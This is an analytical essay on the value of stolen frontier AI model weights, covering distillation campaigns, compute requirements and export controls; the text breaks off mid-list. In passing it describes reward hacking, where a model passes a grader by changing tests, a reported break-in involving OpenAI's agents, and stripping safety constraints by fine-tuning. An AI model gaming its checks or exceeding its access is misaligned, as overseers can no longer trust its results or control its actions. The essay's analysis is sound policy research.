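National Security Journal's *The J-20 "Mighty Dragon"* says China's J-20 fleet has grown to more than 300, some sixteen years after the first flight in January 2011, and mentions a projection of 1,000 by 2030. If the current figure is right, China has more J-20s than the United States bought F-22s (194), though the United States has since switched to buying the F-35. The same outlet's other article reports that the J-20 now has a Chinese engine, the WS-15, that lets it fly faster than sound without afterburners.

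These are brief commentaries, not official figures, and the report on the engine doesn't specify how many aircraft have it or how long it lasts between overhauls. But if the report is broadly correct, Chinese engineers solved a problem for which Gilli and Gilli had seen no solution in early 2019, though long after the F-22 entered service with an engine of this kind. This supports Gilli and Gilli's claim that catching up takes a long time, but weakens the impression that China was stuck.

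Outsiders can observe the dates, the engines at the 2018 air show and, less exactly, the size of the fleet; they can't measure the J-20's radar cross-section from photographs. Gilli and Gilli rightly argue, against many observers, that the J-20's resemblance to the F-22 doesn't show that China copied American technology successfully. But their own claim that the J-20 is less stealthy also relies largely on its visible shape, particularly the small wings near its nose. These may well increase its radar cross-section from the front, but the size of the increase is secret.

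Their case about the J-20's software is weaker still. They had little information on its radar and data processing, so they relied on Chinese media reports of trouble with its flight controls. They also reasoned that a country that couldn't copy the airframe or engines was unlikely to have managed the harder software. In doing so, they assumed much of what the case was supposed to test.

### Theft, purchase or domestic skill

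Theft probably contributed to the airframe and many smaller components. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* describes the case of Su Bin, who admitted to an important role in a conspiracy to steal American military aircraft data. Many of the documents were neither classified nor subject to export controls, but the US Air Force said in 2016 that such thefts had together let China reverse-engineer a wide variety of components. That would have saved money and time. As a victim of these thefts, the Air Force had some reason to stress the damage.

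Buying technology was also important. Russian engines let China fly and test the J-20 for years before it had a suitable engine of its own. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributes better Chinese weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology obtained through trade and espionage. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of China's current military capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but notes that advanced technologies are hard to copy.

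The new engine probably owes the most to domestic skill. The Russian engines that China had bought for the J-20 didn't meet its needs, and it had been trying for decades to develop engines that would. Stolen documents may have helped with particular materials or parts, but no public evidence shows how much. The Diplomat's *Without Foreign Military Tech, Where Would China's Military Be* (2016) had already called the J-20 an apparent engineering breakthrough despite its use of American information. The contributions of theft and domestic skill are hard to separate because the engineers needed skill to use what the hackers stole.

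### Manufacturing a copy and duplicating a file

The United States considered restarting production of its F-22 fighter, and the estimated cost shows how much of the difficulty remains when a country already has the designs. Production had stopped in 2011, and a study that the air force commissioned in 2017 found that restarting it would cost about $10 billion, or a quarter of the procurement cost of the original 194 aircraft. Although the country presumably still had nearly everything a spy could have stolen, much of the money would have gone on restoring the ability to build the aircraft.

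Most of Gilli and Gilli's evidence concerns this ability. Impure metal, loose screws and inexperienced workers matter because a factory has to build every aircraft from scratch and can make new errors each time. By contrast, anyone who obtained the complete file of the F-22's 1.7 million lines of code could copy it exactly, any number of times, without understanding it. They would still need the aircraft's computers and sensors to use it, and a great deal of skill to adapt it to another aircraft. Eastern Bloc programmers found that adapting IBM's operating systems also took great skill.

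Complexity makes manufactured objects harder to copy, but it only makes files harder to adapt or improve. The weights of an AI model are a file, so Gilli and Gilli's argument applies to the hardware needed to run them and to training a successor, but not to copying the weights.

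## What stolen model weights contain and what they leave out

A thief who copies an AI model's weights gets a finished product that he can duplicate exactly and run on any compatible chips with enough memory. He also avoids most of the model's cost. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, cites estimates in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. GPT-4 reportedly needed more than ten terabytes of training data. Those models date from 2023, and Nevo expected costs to keep rising fast. He calls the other things a thief would need "fairly small potatoes" by comparison.

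Banerjee, in the informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks that a thief would learn little about AI research from the weights alone. Banerjee and Nevo can both be right, because Nevo worries most about someone using a stolen model to do harm, while Banerjee's passage is about what a rival developer could learn from the weights. How much a thief gains from the weights depends on what else the thief needs from the developer, and when.

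| What the developer has | What it does | When a thief first needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's answers | To get one working copy |
| Architecture and tokeniser | Specify which calculations to do with the weights, and how to turn text into numbers | To get one working copy |
| Serving software | Runs the model efficiently for many users | To use it in quantity |
| Evaluation methods | Show whether a change made the model better or worse | To adapt it |
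| Training data and tasks | Supply what a model learns from | To build a successor |
| Training code and settings | Control how a model learns | To build a successor |
| Records of failed experiments | Save the team from repeating them | To build a successor |
| The team | Notices and fixes what the documents don't cover | At every stage, but most of all for a successor |

### What the file reveals

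A weights file holds tables of numbers, called tensors. The online forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that the file at least gives the size of every table and probably a helpful name for each.

Suppose the first table has 100,000 rows of 8,000 numbers, and a certain group of tables then occurs 80 times in a row. An engineer who has worked on language models would guess that this one recognises 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text it takes in and produces), represents each token with 8,000 numbers, and processes them in 80 successive layers. Someone without that background would not know what these sizes mean.

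The sizes of the tables don't show which activation function the model applies between them. This is a simple rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero, and the file may not specify it. Developers also usually store the tokeniser, the list that matches each token to a number, in a separate file. One participant suggests trying the standard activation functions in turn and testing the model each time. Each trial costs little and gives a result quickly, an advantage the builders of the TEA laser did not have.

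Trial and error works less well on an unusual design. Another participant guesses that working out an unknown architecture could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, mostly spent reinventing algorithms. This range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but it does show that the effort depends on how far the model departs from published designs.

The file reveals very little about how the developer trained the model. If a million small adjustments moved one weight from 0.12 to 0.47, the file contains only 0.47. It doesn't show which examples caused the adjustments, the order of those examples, or how many earlier attempts the developer abandoned. A reader who replied to Banerjee thought a thief might recover some training data from the weights. That is plausible, because models memorise some passages, but a few passages wouldn't show what data the developer had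 left out or how it had mixed the rest. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal research documents, since a thief could ask it about them.

### Running and adapting a copy

Open-weight models provide a natural experiment, because outsiders regularly receive the weights of models they didn't train. An early case was LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the weights publicly. By mid-March, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and a group at Stanford University had spent less than $600 teaching that version to follow instructions. The group used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples.

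LLaMA was small by current standards, but outsiders have since used much stronger models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026. The safeguards on some closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked part of it, so the company used open-weight models to help. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because its business is distributing such models.

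Skilled people can still struggle with a published model. One participant in the forum discussion recalls that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the software available. A model with a small mistake in its set-up may still produce fluent answers that are slightly worse than they should be. The thief has to know how well the original performs to notice the difference. The owner's published test results would help with a model already on sale, but an unreleased model may have none.

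These cases probably show the shortest time a thief could hope for. Developers of open-weight models want outsiders to succeed, so they usually publish the tokeniser, the software that runs the model and a description of its architecture, while a thief has only what he took. Banerjee and some forum participants expect that anyone able to steal the weights could also steal at least part of the code, which would remove much of this disadvantage.

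Serving many users takes more skill than getting one copy to run. A large model doesn't fit on a single chip, so engineers divide it among several and try to keep them from waiting for one another. They also group requests, because a chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory and can use the fetched weights for the whole group. In an invented example, fetching the weights takes 20 milliseconds and the calculations for each request take a tenth of a millisecond. One request then takes about 20 milliseconds, while a hundred together take 30. A thief with poor serving software might therefore need many times as many chips as the owner to do the same work.

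Free serving software exists for many open-weight models, and it should help with a stolen model that has a similar design. Large AI companies in China also have experience serving their own models to customers. That experience is an independent sign of absorptive capacity, and it is visible before any theft. A criminal gang or a government without an AI industry would find the second stage much harder, although either might be satisfied with a few copies.

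Adapting a stolen model looks easier than adapting IBM's operating systems was for Eastern Bloc programmers. A model's arithmetic is much simpler to reproduce than an IBM mainframe's behaviour, and fine-tuning on a modest set of examples can change how the model behaves without anyone understanding the individual weights. According to CBS News, users can adjust an open-weight model for their own purposes and remove its safety constraints. Nevo expects that a thief could do the same with a stolen model. But fine-tuning works best on things the model can almost do already.

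### Building a successor

A thief who wants a better model than the one he stole has to train it, and training takes know-how that he can't get from the weights. The two main parts of training are pretraining and reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. The developer has to decide which texts to include, how often to repeat the best ones, how large to make the model, and how much to adjust it after each batch. Engineers try out these choices on small models, which are cheap, but some choices that help a small model do nothing for a large one or make its training unstable. Full-scale runs are so expensive that even a rich developer gets few chances to find out which choices fail at scale, much as nuclear weapons designers could test only rarely. Records of failed runs are therefore valuable, and a finished model doesn't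 contain them.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned better grades more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the grades are identical and comparing them teaches the model nothing. The developer therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and must replace them as the model improves. Even a thief who stole the tasks along with the weights would find many of them too easy for the next model.

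Grading also takes experience. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and the grader checks only whether the program passes its tests. The model can pass by changing the tests, and if it does this even occasionally, training will make it do so more often. An experienced team looks for such loopholes and closes them, but a newcomer may take the rising scores as a sign that training is working.

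Stolen weights would still be a great help. The thief could continue training the stolen model, which would spare him a pretraining run until he wanted a larger model or a new design. He could also use it to write tasks, grade attempts and produce examples for training his own model. How much he gained from this would depend on whether he could run reinforcement learning well, which is hard to judge for a company that has never published or sold a model. There is some evidence of how well the leading Chinese companies can do this, much of it from people who accuse them of copying.

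### What distillation says about a follower's skill

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, without needing access to the other model's weights. Toner (2026), in testimony to a United States Senate committee, describes it as routine. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series, and academics commonly use distillation in their research. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

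A company that distils a rival's model still has to train its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens of four characters each, 16 million would come to about 128 gigabytes of text, just over 1% of the ten terabytes that GPT-4 reportedly needed. Carefully chosen answers from a strong model are much more useful per page than ordinary web text, but they can only supplement pretraining.

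The companies' alleged requests also imply skill. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which would have been useful only if DeepSeek could run reinforcement learning itself. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently had a team that knew what it wanted from a better model and could use the results immediately. Anthropic adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

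OpenAI's recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI hides most of this reasoning from users because it is valuable for training other models. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes an internal experiment that tested how much this reasoning would help someone who stole it. The experiment used programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and each training run started from the same pretrained "student" model. Some students trained on the exact reasoning of a stronger "teacher" model, and others on what an ordinary user would see, including summaries of that reasoning.

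According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), student models given the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training than those given only summaries. After further training, they did better only with the most computing power tested. With less, the models given summaries did better. In this experiment, the value of the hidden reasoning depended on whether the copier trained the model further and how much computing power it had. The result is OpenAI's own and covers a narrow set of skills, but the public argument about distillation mostly lacks controlled comparisons like this one.

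Anthropic draws a different lesson from distillation. It argues that much of the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends on capabilities taken from American models, and that outsiders are wrong to see this progress as proof that the companies can innovate around American restrictions on chip exports. If so, these companies are worse at original research than their models suggest. They could still be very good at running, adapting and further training a model that somebody else made, which are the skills a thief would need first.

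### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

In September 2026 three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that the Chinese government probably knew, and that the extraction shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a recent case in which Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its own model's reasoning.

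The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI work, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because volume is a poor measure of how much the recipient gained, as the Stasi's deliveries showed.

One of the advisory's claims about DeepSeek also has inconsistent dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025. They may have been thinking of later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the list can't be right as it stands. They make a better point when they note that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out whatever it spent on getting data from other companies' models.

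At the end of September, OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt, beginning in July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI said the people responsible had not broken its encryption or got into a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI logged 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users but acknowledged that the attempts were "not necessarily successful". It didn't disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

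The October accusations concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on Astra's outputs for new models, which NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* identified as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. If the report is right, the two companies extracted useful training material from a new American model and used it in their own products in less than two months.

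That would be impressively fast, but the evidence is thin. The report rests largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support it (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, 2026). Similar answers from two models don't prove that one was trained on the other. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the claims by the end of October.

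Moonshot denied in July that it had created an earlier model, Kimi K3, by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to its own strength in science and technology. China's commerce ministry replied that American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

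Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites at least one specific allegation of that kind, a claim in the South China Morning Post that the American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, so this is hardly comparable to creating thousands of fraudulent accounts, but it does show that a company can use a rival's outputs and still be a capable developer.

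Anthropic and OpenAI have seen account records that outsiders can't check, so their basic claim that large campaigns took place seems credible. But they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses distillation as an argument for the export controls it has long supported. Nobody has published good evidence of how much the campaigns contributed to Chinese models' progress. The companies' own defences may help answer that question. Anthropic estimates that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, attempts to recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54% of the time against the original GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against a later version. If Chinese models keep improving at the same pace after such changes, distillation probably mattered less than the American agencies believe. This would be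 a rough test, because followers can still learn from the outputs of open-weight models.

### Thefts of weights, code and research notes

The International AI Safety Report 2026 identified no publicly confirmed theft of an advanced model's weights as of December 2025. LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, but Meta had already sent them to researchers outside the company. Several intrusions at AI companies came to light in 2026, but none is a confirmed theft of weights. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and a victim may not notice or may not want to tell anyone. Google threat researchers quoted by CNN say that hackers are increasingly targeting AI models and source code.

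The known cases mostly involve what weights leave out. A Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express describes several. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In July researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main store of code, and reported what they had found. Another firm, Cathedral Systems, said in October that it had reached internal Anthropic channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as less sensitive, mentioning business contacts and basic account records.

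OpenAI's working practices made its code and notes easier to take. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that it kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects besides their own. It also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that its main code repository doesn't contain model weights, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

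An intruder who took code and notes along with the weights would have much of what he needed to attempt a successor model. The training code would show him the settings, and the notes might record failed experiments. The bulk of such material used to offer some protection, because OpenAI's code was dense and hard to navigate, but Reuters points out that AI agents can now search through it. Still, Eastern Bloc programmers who had much of IBM's code discovered that finding the right file is only part of the work. Training code for a large model also depends on the developer's own chips, networks and internal tools, which the thief would have to replace.

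Unwritten know-how is available only from the people who have it, and associates of at least one government seem to have understood this. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. His lawyers didn't respond to Reuters, and the charges have not been proven. A recording device can pick up a company's plans, but an engineer who changes employers also brings years of practice at training models, even if he worked on only a small part of them.

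## Whether a thief has enough computing power

A thief who has the weights and the skill to use them still needs chips, and how many depends on what he wants to do. One server is enough to run the model and answer his questions. Running a large number of autonomous agents takes dozens or hundreds of servers. Training a successor model takes thousands of chips for weeks, plus many experiments beforehand and know-how that the weights don't contain.

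### Running a stolen model

The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, so the best guide is a large open-weight one. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a model of the same name with 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The model is a "mixture of experts", which has many parts and uses only a few of them for each token, about 52 billion parameters in all. The chips have to keep all 1.05 trillion in memory, because the next token may need different ones, but they calculate with only 5% of them at a time.

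If each parameter takes 8 bits, or one byte, the weights fill 1.05 terabytes (TB). A server with eight chips and 1.5 TB of memory can hold them. Each active parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, which makes 104 billion operations per token. Suppose that each chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, and achieves 20% of that in practice:

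8 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.2 = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

3.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 31,000 tokens a second

If each agent produces 50 tokens a second, the server can run about 615 agents from its one copy of the weights. Running 30,000 agents would take 49 servers, or 392 chips.

This is an optimistic bound, because memory often limits a server before arithmetic does. An agent needs memory for its context, meaning the documents, code and earlier steps it is working with. If each token of context takes 50 kilobytes and an agent has 100,000 tokens in its context, a tenth of what Mistral Large 4 allows, it needs 5 gigabytes (GB). The 450 GB left after loading the weights is then enough for 90 agents, not 615, so the 30,000 agents need about 2,700 chips.

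The server also has to read the weights again for every round of tokens. Because many agents use different parts of the model, it reads nearly all the weights each time. At 50 rounds a second, it has to read more than 50 TB a second, not counting the agents' context. A server that could read only half as fast would run its agents at half the speed or less.

Engineering skill can partly make up for a shortage of chips. An essay on longform.social points out that a server with eight H200s has only 1.128 TB of memory. The weights would leave less than 80 GB, enough for 15 of the agents in the example. But engineers can link two such servers and store the weights once across both, which leaves room for about 240 agents. Run separately, the two servers would hold only 30, so a thief who couldn't link them would need eight times as many chips to run the same number of agents.

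A closed model might be much larger than Mistral Large 4. If it had five times as many active parameters, each token would take about five times as much computation.

### Ord's argument about inference

Stolen weights are worth less if the model needs a lot of computing power for each task. Ord (2025) makes this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* about models that improve their answers by first writing out long chains of reasoning. He considers a scenario in which training compute stays at about GPT-4's level while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold.

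In that scenario, stealing the weights saves a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord cites an estimate that this cost has been falling about fourfold each year, so after two years it would be about a sixteenth as high. The thief would still have to pay for inference on every task. If each task took 100 times as many tokens, the 30,000 agents in the example would do only as much work as 300 did before.

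Ord's appendix shows when inference costs more than training. Leaving out the later stages of training, he writes the total compute as roughly:

C ≈ N × D + d × N × I

Training compute scales with N × D and inference compute with N × d × I, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of times people use the model, and I the number of tokens it produces each time. A thief avoids the training compute but still needs the inference compute. Since N appears in both terms, inference overtakes training once d × I is greater than D. Using Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, this happens after 10 billion answers. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens, it happens after only 100 million. The 30,000 agents would produce 10 trillion tokens in 77 days. The formula ignores constants, so it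 gives only an order of magnitude.

Ord's conclusion depends on where developers use the additional inference. In a second scenario he considers, they use it during training. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The program searched through many possible moves before choosing one, and training then taught it to predict the result of that search without doing it. After many repetitions, it could play at roughly the level of a human professional without searching. A thief who stole a language model trained like this would benefit from all that inference without having to run it.

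The reinforcement learning that AI companies already use also uses inference during training, because the model attempts each task many times. Developers can therefore use extra inference both to train a model and to run it. Ord's argument is a good reason to think stolen weights are worth less than the model's best results suggest, but it doesn't show that they are worth little.

### Uses that need few copies

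Some of the most harmful uses of a stolen model may not need a large workforce. A group trying to break into one company's network, or to solve one problem in designing a weapon, could concentrate its computing power on that one task. Ord supports this objection in his appendix, where he notes that someone with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the cost became noticeable compared with the cost of training.

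At the optimistic rate, one server would produce about 2.7 billion tokens a day. Even a tenth of that would be a great deal of reasoning about one target. A weapon would still require materials and workshops, but a lack of computing power probably wouldn't stop the project.

A government that wants to speed up its own AI research also needs chips for experiments, because its agents have to test new training methods by training models. If each of the 30,000 agents had just one chip for its experiments, the government would need 30,000 chips in addition to the 392 that run the agents in the optimistic case.

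A full training run requires a large cluster too. According to NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, Mistral trained its previous large model from scratch on 3,000 H200s. A frontier developer would presumably use many more for a successor to its best model. So a shortage of chips will usually limit a thief's AI research long before it limits his hacking.

### How much compute the United States and China have

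Published estimates of the American advantage in AI computing power range from about fivefold to about fiftyfold, mainly because they count different things.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75% of the total performance of the supercomputers in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes similar shares, 74% and 14%, from a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for China are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is hard to see from outside.

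Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has since used customs and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, cites the same research and reports that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, so counting chips would greatly overstate its computing power.

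A transcript from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, gives an even larger American lead, with roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes this ratio to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and says it refers to training compute. The ratio for all chips can differ, because companies that use much of their computing power to serve customers have less left for training.

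| Source | What it compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Known AI supercomputers | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | AI computing power supplied since 2022, by location | About 7 to 1 |
| Heffernan | Training compute | About 16 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI computing power that each country makes | About 50 to 1 |

The last ratio is so high because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines and memory out of China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get within China in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

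### Smuggled and rented chips

China has far more computing power than its own factories could provide, and some of it is smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody knows.

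Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which further complicates the comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, but Chinese companies may rent some of it. 80,000 Hours reports that the Chinese company Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from Oracle, one of the five, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway. Most of the rented computing power is in Southeast Asia.

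In 2025, according to the same transcript, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. Someone who wanted to run a stolen model there would need to carry only one drive if its weights were the size of Mistral Large 4's.

China has enough chips to run a stolen model on any of these estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, some 30 times what the 30,000 agents in the long-context example need. Engineers would have to adapt the serving software to Huawei's chips, but companies that already run their own models on those chips should be able to do this. The American advantage in computing power matters more after that, because the model's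 owner could run many more copies than the thief and train a successor sooner.

### Export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 but later loosened some of the restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale to China. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing export applications for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip case by case, instead of presuming they would be denied.

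Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* describes licence data that a congressional committee released in November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved 879,000 of these chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added more computing power than Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025. But none had arrived by May, an official said in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing had also told its AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect its own chip industry. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the American limits.

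Until November 2026, American rules mostly allowed Chinese companies to rent the chips that they could not buy. A rule meant to close this gap took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). According to a law firm's summary, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule presumes that the supplier knew if the data centre won't identify its customers well enough. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future supplies.

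The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think chips sent there are unusually likely to end up in other countries. Shipments to companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. Similar pressure has worked before. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

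The limit on rented computing power is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. That is nearly twice the 392 chips needed to run 30,000 agents in the optimistic case, but far fewer than the 2,700 needed with long contexts. A thief could also spread the agents over several data centres. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, but separate agents don't need to be linked as chips in a training run usually do. Ord likewise says that inference in general is much easier than training to divide between locations. The rule should therefore do more to stop a thief from training a successor abroad than from running the stolen model.

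The rule also rescinds the Biden administration's January 2025 controls on exporting model weights. This probably makes little difference to theft, since the government never enforced the controls and a thief wouldn't have applied for a licence.

### Three kinds of thief

China has its own frontier laboratories, so it could use a stolen model almost at once. The main drawback would be that chips running the stolen model couldn't also serve Chinese companies' customers or train their next models. A model much better than their own would easily justify this. The companies could also use the stolen model in their research, but their experiments and training runs would still have to share far fewer chips than the United States has.

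A state without an AI industry could probably afford to run the model. Epoch AI lists an illicit order of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the chips for 30,000 agents would cost about $20 million in the optimistic case and about $135 million with long contexts. Electricity wouldn't be a serious obstacle either. The Horinger data centre uses about two kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the 2,700 chips needed for long contexts would draw less than six megawatts.

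Access to chips differs more between such states than the price does. Iran and North Korea are under the same American controls as China and would have to smuggle chips or rent them in secret, but the United Arab Emirates can import most advanced chips under a presumption of approval. Even a rich state might have to wait, because cloud companies are already short of capacity. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon says it won't be able to meet customers' demand in 2026 or 2027. Any of these states would struggle to train a successor even with thousands of chips, since it would have no experienced team to use them.

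Criminal groups could get only small numbers of chips, but they might not want many. Eight chips at the same price cost $400,000, and one server could run dozens or perhaps hundreds of agents for fraud or hacking. The American limit on rented computing power wouldn't affect an order of this size. Grey-market sellers in China also deal in small quantities, and Epoch AI's list of cases includes a college student with six chips. A cloud company might notice criminal use, but the fraudulent accounts behind the distillation campaigns show how hard it can be to identify customers.

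Criminals can already download strong open-weight models legally, so using a stolen model helps them only if it is clearly better at the crimes they have in mind. They could also sell the weights to a government or company that has the chips to run them, and would then need hardly any computing power of their own.

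## Whether a stolen AI system can supply the missing expertise

A thief who has enough chips to train a successor model still needs people who know how to do it. Earlier followers had to find such people or train them. The captured B-29s showed Tupolev's engineers what a finished bomber looked like, but not how to build one. A stolen AI system might be able to write training code, run experiments and explain how to train AI systems. It would then provide some of the know-how that the thief needs to use it.

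In Cohen and Levinthal's equation, spying raises θ, the share of other people's knowledge that reaches the firm, but not g, the fraction that the firm can absorb. A stolen system that could teach engineers or do their work would raise g too. A skilled defector can also raise g, but he knows only part of the work and can be in only one place, while a thief can run as many copies of a model as his chips allow.

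### Four premises

The argument that a theft could make up for the thief's lack of expertise has four premises:

1. The system has the expertise that the thief lacks.
2. The thief can get the system to share this expertise or apply it for him.
3. The thief can tell its good advice from its bad advice, or doesn't need to.
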